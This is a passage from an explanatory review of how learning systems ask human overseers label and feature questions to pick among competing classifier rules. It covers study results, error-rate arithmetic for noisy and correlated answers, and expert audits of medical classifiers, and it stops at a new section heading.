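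On average, people found 65% of the top 20 terms, and 58% of the terms they marked were in the top 20. A classifier trained on 50 labelled documents found 38% of the top 20, and 35% of the terms it chose were correct. People took 2.8 seconds to judge a term and 14.3 seconds to label a document.

Some apparent mistakes were cases where the participant didn't know the answer. One participant didn't mark "ct" as relevant to company earnings because she didn't know it stood for "cents" until she read the documents later. The same button covered "not relevant" and "don't know", so the system would have treated her answer as a judgement that "ct" was irrelevant.

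Another participant often confused earnings reports with news of company takeovers, so her document labels were poor. But she found 14 of the top 20 terms and marked only five others. She could tell that "shares" would help to separate the topics without knowing which topic it indicated. So feature queries can work even with an overseer who would answer label queries badly. They aren't necessarily easier to answer, though, since participants rated documents slightly easier to judge than terms, and those who knew little about a topic found the terms very hard.

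To measure the effect on learning, Raghavan and colleagues replayed the recorded answers in a simulation. In each round, the system got the label of one document and the answers for ten terms. It then multiplied the counts of the relevant terms by ten so that the classifier would rely on them more. The table gives F1, which is 1 for a perfect classifier and combines the share of the classifier's picks that belong to the topic with the share of the topic's documents that it finds.

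| Task | 7 documents | 7 documents and terms | 22 documents | 22 documents and terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball or hockey | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Cars or motorcycles | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Company earnings | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Middle East politics | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| Hurricane Mitch | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.58 |

The answers helped on every task, though they were far from perfect. But the comparison leaves out the time people would spend judging terms. By the seventh document, the system could have asked people about 50 terms. At the average speeds, seven documents and 50 terms take about four minutes, while 22 documents alone take a little over five. On four of the five tasks, the 22 documents alone gave a better classifier. The terms clearly saved time only for Hurricane Mitch, where a couple of names provide most of the useful information.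 People might judge terms faster in a list, which would make the comparison more favorable to terms.

Later software made this kind of questioning practical. *Closing the Loop* (Settles, 2011) describes DUALIST, a program that learns from labels on both words and documents and runs fast enough for a person to use it live.

### Predictive or intended

The ranking used to score these answers measures whether a term predicts the label, not whether anyone wants the classifier to use it. Under the instructions, too, a term was relevant if it was more likely to occur in one class than in the other.

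The difference hardly matters for the hurricanes, but it matters a great deal for the newsgroup posts about atheism and Christianity, where Ribeiro and colleagues found a classifier relying on posters' names. Under Raghavan and colleagues' instructions, the name of someone who constantly posts about atheism is a relevant term. Ribeiro and colleagues instead asked workers to remove words that shouldn't count.

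The birdwatcher and the ecologist, who have the same photographs and labels but want different rules, show how much depends on the wording. The table gives the truthful answers of each:

| Question | Birdwatcher | Ecologist |
|---|---|---|
| Is water more common behind the birds labelled 1? | Yes | Yes |
| Would seeing the water help someone guess the label? | Yes | Yes |
| Should the water decide the label? | No | Yes |
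| Does a duck in a forest belong with the ducks on lakes? | Yes | No |

The answers to the top two questions are already in the data, so the system learns nothing from them about what the overseer wants. An answer to either of the other two would be enough to determine it.

"Does water matter?" is harder to classify. A birdwatcher could truthfully say yes, because ducks live on water, or no, because a duck away from water is still a duck. If the system takes "yes" to mean that it may use the background, it will learn the wrong rule from a true answer. The question about the duck in the forest avoids this problem because it asks how to label a specific case. The system can put this label query in words even if the collection contains no such photograph.

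### What people ask, and what they answer

People who have to learn from ambiguous examples ask about features too. In *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions* (Cakmak and Thomaz, 2012), 12 people watched two videos of each of four tasks, such as stacking coloured discs to represent a sandwich. They could ask an experimenter anything before trying the task themselves. If the top disc was green in both videos, for example, someone might ask whether it had to be green.

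Participants asked about 41 questions each. On average, 82% of these were about features, 14% asked whether an action was right, and 4% asked for another demonstration. The feature questions came in four forms:

| Form | Share of feature questions | An equivalent for bird photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Does it matter? | 28% | Does the background matter? |
| Does it have to be this? | 35% | Does the background have to be water? |
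| Can it be this? | 27% | Can the background be forest? |
| What can it be? | 10% | What can the background be? |

Most people preferred to ask about a particular value of a feature rather than whether the feature mattered in general. In 59% of the feature questions, they also pointed at an object, made a gesture or acted out what they meant.

Cakmak and Thomaz then had a humanoid robot called Simon ask the questions. Eighteen people taught it to pour cereal, salt a salad and pour a drink. After two demonstrations of each skill, Simon asked two scripted questions. For the cereal, it performed a movement and asked whether that was right, which is a label query. For the salt, it moved to a new starting position and asked for a demonstration. For the drink, it asked feature queries, such as whether it could pour from different heights, and moved the bottle to show what it meant.

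| Kind of question | Time to ask | Time to answer | People who called it smartest | People who called it easiest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 14.1 s | 3.3 s | 3 | 10 |
| Demonstration | 7.4 s | 24.1 s | 2 | 3 |
| Feature | 9.6 s | 7.2 s | 13 | 5 |

People clearly thought the feature queries were the smartest. The differences in ease were small enough to be due to chance. Feature queries took longer to answer than label queries, mainly because a few participants, none of them native English speakers, needed to hear the question again. Without these cases, the average answer took 4.1 seconds. Each kind of question was paired with only one skill, so some of the differences may come from the skills.

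The researchers didn't measure whether the answers were right, but the participants' comments show one way the answers could be wrong. Fifteen of the 18 participants answered the feature queries with a plain yes or no, and 17 did so for the label queries, but some weren't satisfied with their answers. One explained afterwards that the "yes" held only if the cereal box was full. A system that recorded that "yes" as a general rule would be wrong about half-empty boxes, even though the teacher knew about the exception. Another participant couldn't give a yes or no about pouring from different heights because "it depended". Some kept their answers short because they didn't trust the robot to understand more.

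*How Much Should a Robot Trust the User Feedback?* reports a study in which 24 people trained a robot to recognise poses. The robot sometimes learned less well because people's answers about which features mattered were too simple. Giving the answers less weight preserved the advantage of asking questions, even when people answered inaccurately.

Better wording might prevent some of these errors. *How robots' questions affect the accuracy of the human responses* (Rosenthal, Dey and Veloso, 2009) studied whether people answer more accurately when a robot adds context to its question or says how uncertain it is, according to *Active Learning with Mixed Query Types in Learning from Demonstration*. The blog post *Ask The Right Question* (2012) describes similar tests with 48 Pittsburgh residents. One robot watched people build with toy blocks and asked for help identifying colours and shapes.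 Another led people through a building and asked for help finding a room. Participants were working against the clock and could ignore the robots, but they answered more carefully when a robot said it was unsure.

Anyone can check the answers to those questions by looking at the block or the door. Stating uncertainty may also make an overseer try harder on a feature query, but effort won't help someone who misinterprets "Does water matter?"

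Context could help with that, as it did for the participant who learned what "ct" meant, but it could also mislead. If the system illustrates its question with photographs from fully matched training data, the overseer sees only ducks on lakes and woodpeckers in forests, and may conclude that the water matters. To avoid this, the photographs would have to include a duck away from water.

A system can also ask which feature mattered when a person compares two options. Suppose a person prefers a slow movement far from a laptop to a fast one close to it. They may have chosen it for its speed or for its distance from the laptop. Asking "Was it the speed or the distance?" could reveal which, without showing them another pair of movements, provided they know why they made the choice.

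### When one answer removes a feature

Depending on how the system uses it, a wrong answer to a feature query can do more harm than a wrong label, which is one bad example among many.

Bobu, Paxton and colleagues, in *Learning Perceptual Concepts by Bootstrapping from Human Queries*, designed a robot that learns what a person means by words such as "near", "above" and "upright". The robot eventually has to recognise these from three-dimensional camera data, which would take far too many labels. It therefore starts with a simpler description of each scene, consisting of the objects' positions, orientations and sizes, and asks three questions:

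1. Does the concept concern a single object?
2. Does it depend on the objects' absolute positions or on their positions relative to each other?
3. Do the objects' sizes matter?

The robot uses the answers to determine which parts of the description to drop. It then learns the concept from labelled scenes and uses the learned concept to label 80,000 simulated scenes for training the network that reads the camera data.

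The three answers made learning considerably faster for all nine concepts tested. However, Bobu and colleagues used a simulated person who always answered the three questions correctly. They found that the method could usually tolerate 1% to 10% wrong labels but did much worse at 25%. They cautioned that people's mistakes, unlike the simulated ones, may not be random.

The researchers didn't test wrong answers to the three questions, but one could arise with "above", which they define in two ways. One definition uses the angle between the objects, and the other uses how much they overlap when seen from overhead. Size matters only for the overlap definition. Someone who has that definition in mind could still easily say that size doesn't matter, since "above" sounds like a matter of position. The robot would then discard the sizes and be unable to tell some scenes apart. For example, a cup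 20 centimetres to one side of centre is above a wide tray but not above a saucer, and without sizes the two scenes look identical. More labels couldn't fix this, and the robot would copy the mistake into its 80,000 scenes. If the person wrongly said that size did matter, the robot would only need more labels than necessary.

The method of Lage and Doshi-Velez (2020), in *Learning Interpretable Concept-Based Models with Human Feedback*, has the opposite weakness. It builds concepts from the detailed codes in medical records, such as individual diagnoses and drugs. A clinician starts the concept "anxiety" with a single code, perhaps "generalized anxiety". The system then proposes further codes one at a time, and the clinician accepts or rejects each of them. The concept is present in a patient's record if

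Σ_i A_i x_i ≥ 1

where x_i is the number of times code i appears in the record, and A_i is 1 if the clinician has accepted that code and 0 if not. One accepted code is therefore enough.

To choose a proposal, the system first shortlists the codes that would most help it predict, for example, whether a doctor will prescribe a certain kind of drug. It then picks the one the clinician seems most likely to accept, based on earlier answers about similar codes. The clinician is needed because a code that improves the predictions might not belong to the concept. A code for insomnia might improve them, but insomnia isn't anxiety. Unlike the participants who judged words in documents, the clinician is supposed to reject such codes even when they predict well.

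Lage and Doshi-Velez tested the method on psychiatric records and restaurant reviews, using concepts they had written themselves. After ten proposals per concept, the learned concepts were right for 77.8% of the psychiatric records and 70.7% of the restaurants. A system that instead asked whether a concept applied to whole records or restaurants got 59.8% and 61.2%. Again, no people took part. A simulated user accepted every term on the researchers' list and rejected all others, and Lage and Doshi-Velez leave open how accurately real people would answer.

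A wrong "yes" could mislabel many patients. Suppose that out of 1,000 patients, 100 have a code for anxiety and another 150 have a code for insomnia but none for anxiety. If the clinician accepts the insomnia code, the system will label 250 patients as anxious, and 150 of those labels will be wrong. A wrong "no" misses only the patients who have no other accepted code.

Raghavan and colleagues expected people to make mistakes, so they gave the chosen terms more weight but didn't delete the rest. That way, later documents could still correct a bad answer.

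### Clarifying questions from a language model

In these experiments, the researchers wrote the questions or the system filled them in from a fixed list of features. A language model can write its own. Given an ambiguous request, it can proceed as follows:

1. Write down several readings of the request.
2. Write down some questions it could ask.
3. Work out how the user would answer each question under each reading.
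4. Ask the question with the highest information gain, which is the one that divides the readings most evenly if they are equally likely and the answers are certain.
5. Discard the readings that don't fit the answer, and repeat if more than one is left.

Suppose someone with a collection of bird photographs asks a model to "pick out the water ones". The model comes up with four readings, which it considers equally likely:

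- A: the bird is a waterbird
- B: there is water in the background
- C: both
- D: either

| Question | A | B | C | D | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should I include a duck on a lake? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0 bits |
| Does the background matter? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.81 bits |
| Does the kind of bird matter? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 0.81 bits |
| Should I include a duck in a forest? | Yes | No | No | Yes | 1 bit |
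| Should I include a woodpecker by a lake? | No | Yes | No | Yes | 1 bit |

The best questions are the ones about the duck in the forest and the woodpecker by the lake, which together identify the reading. If the user says yes to the duck and no to the woodpecker, only A is left. The two feature queries can't always identify the reading. A user who says that the background and the kind of bird both matter might mean C or D, because those answers don't specify how to combine the two features.

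The model could also list the four readings and ask the user to choose one, which would provide 2 bits at once. This is harder for the user, who has to notice that "both" and "either" classify a duck in a forest differently.

The calculation assumes that users answer every question correctly and that the right reading is on the list. If the user wanted photographs in which the bird is swimming, none of the four readings would be right. They would reject both the duck in the forest and the woodpecker by the lake, leaving C. The model would then include a duck standing on the shore, although the user had answered every question correctly. A set of heads that lacks the intended feature has the same problem. Adding "none of these" to the list would help only if the user noticed that the listed readings differed from what they meant.

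Li, Bansal and colleagues (2026), in *Human-LLM Collaborative Feature Engineering for Tabular Learning*, addressed a related problem, which is when a question is worth a person's time. In their system, a language model suggests new columns for a table of data. For a table about airline passengers, it might suggest dividing each flight's delay by its length. A separate statistical model estimates how much each suggestion would improve a classifier, with a margin of error. It selects a leading suggestion, a, and a runner-up, b, and asks an expert which is better only if

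g_b + m_b > g_a − m_a and m_a + m_b ≥ c

where g is the estimated improvement, m is the margin, and c is the cost of asking. Suppose the estimates are 6 ± 3 for a and 5 ± 2 for b, and the cost is 4. The runner-up could be as good as 7 and the leader as bad as 3, and the margins add up to 5, so the system asks. With margins of 1 each, the two ranges would still overlap, but the system wouldn't ask because too little is at stake. It treats the expert's choice as evidence to combine with its own estimates, so a single mistaken answer doesn't have to decide the outcome.

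In the main tests, the expert's answers came from the language model GPT-4o. With a neural network as the classifier, the method reduced error on 13 datasets by an average of 7.2% compared with the best rival method when it didn't use these answers, and by 9.0% when it did. With another type of classifier, the reductions were 9.0% and 11.2%. The answers made the result slightly worse in 3 of the 26 comparisons.

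Li and colleagues also recruited 31 machine-learning engineers, researchers and students to work on the airline data. Those who compared suggestions when prompted got better results, finished sooner and found the work less demanding than those who led the process by writing instructions. No group ran the system without human input, so the study can't separate the value of people's answers from the value of the method. It also doesn't report how often people picked the better suggestion.

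"Better" in this study means more accurate on held-out data from the same source. If the data came from the fully matched Waterbirds set, a column describing the background would easily count as better. The participants also started by looking at importance scores for the original columns. An expert who had just seen "background" ranked near the top would have good reason to choose a suggestion based on it.

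## What wrong answers do to the number of questions needed

People sometimes give wrong answers, but a system can correct for this by asking more questions, as long as people are right more often than not and their mistakes are independent. The number of extra questions is easiest to work out by starting with an overseer who never makes a mistake.

### When every answer is right

Lee and colleagues worked out how many labels DivDis needs to pick the best of N heads. The system gets labels for m random images from the target set and keeps the head with the fewest errors. Let Δ be the gap in risk (here, the error rate on target images) between the best head and the second best. The calculation has four steps:

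1. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a head's error rate on m random images is likely to be from its true error rate. The probability that the two differ by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2mε²).
2. The system can pick the wrong head only if at least one measured rate is off by Δ/2 or more. With ε = Δ/2, the probability of this is at most 2e^(−mΔ²/2) for each head.
3. The probability that it happens to at least one of the N heads is no more than the sum of the separate probabilities, 2N e^(−mΔ²/2). This step is called a union bound.
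4. Setting that sum equal to δ, the acceptable chance of failure, and solving for m gives

m = 2 log(2N/δ) / Δ²

where log is the natural logarithm. The published proof states step 2 the wrong way round, calling failure a superset of these measurement errors when it is a subset, but the formula is correct.

For two heads, a 5% chance of failure and a gap of 0.5, the formula gives 35.1, so 36 labels are enough. The result assumes the images are chosen at random and every label is correct. It therefore doesn't cover active querying, which picks images on which the heads disagree.

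The formula is also cautious because it must hold for any heads with that gap. Suppose the bird head is always right and the background head is right only when the background matches, which is half the time, so the gap is 0.5. With four random labels, the system fails only if all four images match and it then guesses wrong, which happens about 3% of the time. On the pictures that join a digit to a vehicle, Lee and colleagues found that 32 random labels were enough.

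### Independent errors

Now suppose that each answer is wrong with probability η, whatever the image. A head whose true error rate is l will disagree with the overseer's answer if exactly one of them is wrong, which happens with probability

l(1 − η) + (1 − l)η = η + (1 − 2η)l

The η at the front is the same for every head, so it doesn't affect the comparison. But the gap between the heads shrinks from Δ to (1 − 2η)Δ. Since the formula divides by the square of the gap, the number of labels grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2η)².

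| Answer error rate | Gap that remains | Labels by the formula | Labels for the bird and background heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 36 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 98 | 14 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 877 | about 130 |

The last column applies the same 5% limit to the example above. In both columns, raising the error rate from 0.2 to 0.4 adds far more questions than raising it from 0 to 0.2. At 0.5, the answers contain no information, so no number of them is enough.

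Error rates in this range are realistic for hard questions. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested whether 323 people recruited online understood what units in an image network respond to. Participants saw two copies of a photograph, each with a different part covered, and chose the one that would activate the unit more. They were right 60% of the time without examples of what the unit responds to, and 66% to 68% of the time with examples. At 68% correct, the error rate is 0.32, which multiplies the number of labels in the formula by nearly eight.

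### Counting answers as votes

When a system asks only about images on which two heads disagree, every answer is a vote for one head or the other.

*The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (Nowak, 2009) explains the advantage in terms of the gap. Two heads that agree on an image are both right or both wrong about it, so including those images only shrinks the gap. In the example above, the gap is 0.5 over all images and 1 over the mismatched ones. If only 10% of the images were mismatched, the gap would be 0.1 over all images and still 1 over the mismatched ones.

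The table shows how often the majority picks the wrong head if the errors are independent and one head is always right.

| Answer error rate | 1 answer | 3 answers | 5 answers | 9 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 10.4% | 5.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.4 | 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% | 26.7% |

Real heads make mistakes too, with the same effect as the overseer's mistakes. If the better head and the overseer are each right on 80% of the disputed images, only 68% of the overseer's answers match the better head (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). The majority of nine answers then picks the wrong head 12.5% of the time, compared with 2% if the better head were always right.

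The system can decide after each answer whether to ask again. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (Gu and Xu, 2023) analyses a rule that updates the odds after every answer and stops once one side is likely enough. At an error rate of 0.2, each answer multiplies the odds by four (0.8/0.2) in favour of the side it supports, so a lead of three answers gives odds of 64 to 1. Waiting for that lead takes 4.8 answers on average and leaves a 1.5% chance of error, which is better than always asking nine times.

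But the rule depends on knowing the error rate. If the system assumes 0.2 and the true rate is 0.4, it still stops at a lead of three. It then picks the wrong head 23% of the time while reporting a 1.5% chance of error.

### Choosing among many rules

With 16 equally likely rules and perfect answers, four questions are enough if each one halves the number of rules left. Wrong answers reduce the information in each reply to

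1 − H(η), where H(η) = −η log₂ η − (1 − η) log₂(1 − η)

At an error rate of 0.2, each answer gives at most 0.28 bits of information. Identifying one rule out of 16 takes four bits, so a system needs at least 4/0.28, or about 14, answers on average to identify the rule with near certainty.

That is a minimum, and practical methods may need more. Burnashev and Zigangirov published a well-known one in 1974, in *An interval estimation problem for controlled observations*. It performs noisy binary search, which means finding a position in an ordered list when some of the answers to "higher or lower?" are wrong. As Gu and Xu describe it, the average number of questions for n positions and a chance of failure δ is at most

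( log₂ n + log₂(1/δ) + log₂((1 − η)/η) ) / ( 1 − H(η) )

For 16 positions, a 5% chance of failure and an error rate of 0.2, this comes to 37.

Nowak extended the search to competing features that have no natural order, such as birds, water and brightness. One approach is to repeat each question and take the majority answer. With four questions and an error rate of 0.2, the system would need 11 answers to each, or 44 in all, to keep the overall chance of failure below 5%.

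Nowak's preferred approach gives every rule a weight. After each answer, the system multiplies a rule's weight by 1 − β if the rule predicted that answer and by β if it didn't, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. It then asks the question that splits the total weight most evenly between the possible answers. The designer has to set β above the true error rate, so that no answer shifts the weights too far. A wrong answer lowers the intended rule's weight but never to zero, so later correct answers can raise it again.

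A search like this is fast only if it can ask questions that split the rules fairly evenly. Suppose each of 16 heads has a single image on which it differs from the other 15. Each question then tests just one head, and the system might need 15 questions even if every answer is correct.

Nowak also assumes that repeating a question produces an independent answer. But a person who called a duck a landbird because they mistook the species will probably do so again. Gu and Xu note that no sorting method can get the whole order right with near certainty if it can compare each pair of items only once, however small the error rate. An overseer's second answer about the same photograph may add almost no information, so the system should ask about a different photograph.

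### When most people are wrong

The principle that more votes help is known as Condorcet's jury theorem. If voters are independent and each is right more than half the time, the probability that the majority is right rises towards certainty as voters are added (*Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, 2020).

When people are right less than half the time, a majority vote is less accurate than one person's answer. People who saw the concept display in the experiment by Sixt and colleagues were right about 32% of the time. If nine people answered independently with that accuracy, the majority would be right only 12.5% of the time.

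A designer who knew that people got a question wrong 68% of the time could, in principle, get useful information by reversing their answers. But learning this requires testing people on questions with known answers, and the result might not hold for a feature that nobody foresaw. Accuracy with the concept display also varied widely between features, so no single correction would have suited them all, even within one experiment.

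### One misunderstanding, many wrong answers

Mistakes are often not independent. An overseer who misunderstands the task will make the same mistake on image after image. Suppose 90% of overseers understand what "waterbird" means and label 95% of the disputed images correctly. The other 10% think it means any bird near water, so they get 95% of these images wrong. The average error rate is 14%. If errors were independent, the majority of nine answers from one overseer would be wrong only 0.4% of the time. Instead, it is wrong about 10% of the time, because an overseer who misunderstands the word will almost always get most of the nine images wrong. More images of the same kind won't help, but a question in a different form might, such as asking in words whether a duck in a forest is a waterbird.

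Different people can also make the same mistake. In *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations*, Totakura, Singh and colleagues (2026) paid online workers to sort 3,000 texts from each of three collections, then counted the texts that every worker got wrong. The last column gives the most such texts they could have expected if each worker's errors had fallen on texts at random.

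| Collection | Workers | Average accuracy | Texts that everyone got wrong | Expected at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News stories | 10 | 74% | 89 | 0.004 |
| Consumer complaints | 10 | 79% | 36 | 0.0006 |
| Film plots | 9 | 57% | 16 | 1.7 |

One of the 89 news stories reported that currency traders expected the dollar to fall. Nine workers labelled it "business" and one labelled it "sports", but the dataset's label was "world". Many readers would agree with the nine. The workers may have understood the story but not known where whoever labelled the dataset drew the line between "business" and "world", and asking more workers wouldn't have helped with that.

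In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List give a general reason for such agreement. They argue that jurors' votes are independent only if nothing but the truth connects them. In practice, jurors all see the same evidence, and if it is misleading, it can mislead them all. People who look at the same saliency map or row of photographs are in a similar position. Asking more people gives a better estimate of how people read the display, which may differ from what the model does.

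An average error rate can't reveal this problem. The table compares two sets of questions that people answer correctly 80% of the time on average.

| | One answer wrong | Majority of nine wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Every question has 80% accuracy | 20% | 2.0% |
| Four fifths of questions have 95% accuracy, one fifth have 20% | 20% | 19.6% |

In the second row, the nine people almost always get the easy questions right and the misleading ones wrong, so asking more than one person hardly helps.

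*Odds Law* (2026) gives a rough way to measure the loss. If the correlation between any two people's errors is γ, then n people are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)γ)

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.1, nine people are worth five, and a thousand are worth about ten. The formula describes only how much the share of votes varies. If most people are right on every question, a large enough majority will still find the correct answer, but more slowly. Correlation sets a lasting limit when there are questions that most people get wrong. Even then, a majority usually does better than one person. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) credits Ladha with showing in 1992 that this holds under broad conditions, though the advantage shrinks as the correlation rises.

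Using AI models in place of people wouldn't remove the problem. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) uses correlations measured between open-weight models from different families. For agents that are each right 80% of the time, even an unlimited number of votes would leave between 21% and 90% of a single agent's errors, reducing the error rate from 20% to between about 4% and 18%.

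Shared errors also make agreement weaker evidence that an answer is right. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulated panels of 14 advisers who were each right 70% of the time. When their errors were independent, at least two advisers took each side on about 95% of questions. When their errors were correlated, at the stronger of the two levels simulated, this fell to 63%. Panels with at most one dissenter were therefore much more common, and panels in which everyone was wrong were too.

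### Informative questions and harder questions

The calculations so far use the same error rate for every question, but a system that picks the most informative questions may pick the ones people find hardest. *Active Learning with Imperfect Labels* (2025) reports that the examples a model is most uncertain about typically have more wrong labels. It proposes limiting the expected number of wrong labels when choosing what to ask.

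The workers hired by Totakura and colleagues show the same pattern. One method chose texts at random and another used uncertainty sampling, but both assigned workers at random. The table gives the share of questions that got a correct label.

| Collection | Random texts | Texts the model was unsure about |
|---|---|---|
| News stories | 71% | 66% |
| Consumer complaints | 72% | 67% |
| Film plots | 57% | 50% |

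The figures are averages over only three runs and vary a fair amount, but the difference is in the same direction in all three collections. Uncertainty sampling also produced one of the weaker classifiers on the news stories.

Totakura and colleagues tested eight methods on the same answers. No method was best everywhere, but those that sent the same text to several workers tended to beat those that tried to find the single best worker. On the film plots, the most successful method sent out only four texts per round and labeled three of them correctly. The least successful labeled about 28 texts, fewer than half of them correctly.

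When the researchers replaced the human workers with machine-learning models, as earlier studies had usually done, most methods stopped improving or got worse. Simulated errors may therefore be a poor guide to how a method performs with people.

Simulations make it easier to control the error rate. In *Deep Active Re-Labeling*, Forhad and Shi (2026) randomly changed some labels in image datasets. With moderate noise, choosing the most informative images did worse than choosing at random, because those images influence the classifier most, so a wrong label on one does more damage.

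Their remedy was to use part of the budget to ask again about images whose labels looked suspicious. In one test, the simulated annotator confused similar handwritten digits, such as 1 and 7. Final accuracy was 70.1% without repeated questions, 74.2% when the system repeated questions at random, and 84.9% when it chose which ones to repeat. However, their analysis of repeated labelling assumes that errors are independent, and a person who reads a badly written 7 as a 1 may well make the same mistake when asked again.

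Wrong labels are especially harmful when there are only a few labels. In *Active Learning with a Noisy Annotator*, Shafir, Hacohen and Weinshall (2025) studied methods that label one typical image from each region of a dataset, so a single mistake can misrepresent all the similar images. They note that images which are hard to label tend to be similar to one another, so the errors cluster. Their method keeps requesting labels in a region until it has one that looks reliable. It judges reliability by comparing labels with those of similar images, so it might not detect the errors if an overseer gets a whole cluster wrong.

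However, a disambiguating example doesn't have to be hard to label, as the duck in a bamboo forest shows. DivDis looks for confident disagreement, so it should favour clear cases more than uncertainty sampling does. None of these studies measured how often people mislabel the images DivDis selects.

### "Cannot tell" and second opinions

Letting people say they can't tell is useful if they would otherwise guess. Suppose an overseer can see the bird clearly in 60% of the disputed photographs and tosses a coin for the rest. The error rate is 20%, and waiting until one answer leads the other by three takes nearly five questions on average. If the overseer says "cannot tell" instead of guessing, every remaining answer is right. The system can then stop at the first one, which takes 1.7 questions on average.

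The option to decline doesn't help with mistakes that people are unaware of. The workers in the study by Totakura and colleagues declined to label only 3% to 8% of texts on average, and they mislabeled a much larger share. The researchers suggest also letting people give a second choice. For the story about the dollar, several workers might have put "world" second, which would have given the system evidence that the categories overlap.

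Asking several people helps most when their mistakes have separate causes, such as a slip of the finger or a moment's inattention. Other people can also check whether a photograph shows a duck, or what a row of photographs has in common, but their votes can't settle what the overseer meant. Nine birdwatchers with a different feature in mind would outvote the ecologist, and the system would learn the wrong rule.

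### What the answers cost in time

Published timings come from very different tasks, so any comparison is rough. In the robot study by Cakmak and Thomaz, a label query or a feature query each took about 17 seconds to ask and answer, while requesting and receiving a demonstration took about 31 seconds. The table assumes 17 seconds per question, with questions continuing until one of two rules leads by enough to keep the chance of choosing the wrong one below 5%.

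| Answer error rate | Lead needed | Average number of answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 2.4 | 41 seconds |
| 0.2 | 3 | 4.8 | 82 seconds |
| 0.3 | 4 | 9.3 | 2.6 minutes |
| 0.4 | 8 | 37 | 10 minutes |

The error rate affects the time needed much more than the form of the question does. A demonstration takes less than twice as long as a label, but raising the error rate from 0.2 to 0.4 multiplies the time by more than seven. Spending an extra 17 seconds explaining each question would be worthwhile if it halved an error rate of 0.4.

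A faster kind of question can still make up for some mistakes. In the study by Raghavan and colleagues, judging a word took about a fifth as long as labelling a document. If people mislabel 10% of documents, they could misjudge about 31% of words and still provide as much information per second, assuming both kinds of question divide the possible rules equally well. Describing a classifier's errors in words takes longer. It took users of Clarify 2.7 minutes per dataset, enough time to label about 11 documents.

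### A wrong choice compared with no question

The alternative to asking is usually to accept whatever ordinary training produces. Let R be the accuracy of the right head, W that of the wrong head, and D that of the ordinary model. If the system ends up with the wrong head with probability e, asking gives better accuracy on average when

e < (R − D) / (R − W)

On the fully matched Waterbirds data, Lee and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 82.4% for the selected head and 7.0% for ordinary training. Suppose the wrong head also scores 7%, so that a wrong choice does no worse than ordinary training. Even an overseer who chose correctly only one time in eight would then raise the average to about 16%, and choosing by coin toss would raise it to about 45%.

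The better the ordinary model is, the more accurate the final choice must be for asking to be worthwhile. If the ordinary model scores 60%, the right head 80% and the wrong head 10%, the final choice must be wrong less than 29% of the time. A single answer with a 20% error rate would meet that standard, but one with a 40% error rate wouldn't. Nine independent answers, each with a 40% error rate, would only just meet it. On the photographs where wavy hair was the label, even the head chosen with correct labels did worse than ordinary training, so asking would not have been worthwhile even with a perfect overseer.

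A wrong answer can also do harm that accuracy doesn't measure, because a developer who believes the overseer has confirmed the feature may stop testing for mistakes. The system can limit this harm by keeping the rejected head and occasionally asking the overseer about new images on which the two heads disagree.

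## Questions the overseer cannot answer

Asking more questions corrects for wrong answers only if the overseer knows the right answer and usually gives it. Some overseers can't see the feature in question, or don't know enough to judge it. In other cases, one of the competing rules is to predict what the overseer will answer, so no answer can count against it. Overseers may also be undecided about what they mean.

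### Features that experts miss or can't judge

In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023) tested how much experts can find out about a medical classifier. They audited five programs, including two smartphone apps, that tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless look-alikes. For each program, they trained image generators to make two altered copies of a skin photograph, one that the program classified as benign and one that it classified as malignant. They trained the generators to change only what affected the program's output, which guards against accidental changes like the background change that misled people in the experiment by Sixt and colleagues.

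Two dermatologists independently examined thousands of these images without knowing how the program had classified them. For each pair, they said which copy looked more like melanoma, then described the differences in their own words.

They noted a darker lesion in more than half the pairs, a sign dermatologists also use. But they also found differences in the surrounding skin, including hair, brown spots, skin grooves and an overall pink tint. Some of these differences pushed one program towards "malignant" and another towards "benign".

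The pink tint was easy to check. DeGrave and colleagues digitally shifted the colour of 20,260 images and ran the programs again. With pinker images, one program leaned more towards benign and another more towards malignant, in line with the dermatologists' notes. This also supported the view that the tint came from lighting or colour balance. Most of the other features haven't been tested this way, because no existing technique can reliably change them one at a time.

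The dermatologists also noticed that the "malignant" copies often had darker background skin. This could reflect skin tone, dim lighting or the camera's settings, and no one can tell which from the generated images. Showing the dermatologists more pairs wouldn't help, because the generator would mix these causes in those too. Photographs of the same skin under different lighting might help.

Even a feature that experts can name may be hard to judge. Brown spots can be a sign of sun exposure, which raises the risk of melanoma, but no established guideline uses them for diagnosis. Whether a program should use them depends partly on how well they predict melanoma in new patients, which a dermatologist can't work out by looking at more images.

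Experts may not notice some features at all. DeGrave and colleagues warn that people may overlook patterns peculiar to AI, and that a change too subtle to notice can still have a large effect on a prediction. Doctors can easily see a chest drain on an X-ray, but blur is harder to show them, because the saliency maps tested by Adebayo and colleagues marked it poorly. In *Using a Visual Turing Test to Evaluate the Realism of Generative Adversarial Network (GAN)-Based Synthesized Myocardial Perfusion Images*, cardiologists did no better than chance at telling computer-generated heart scans from real ones. Their average score rose by about 20% the second time, so practice may help, but until it does, asking them more questions won't.

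### When one of the rules predicts the overseer

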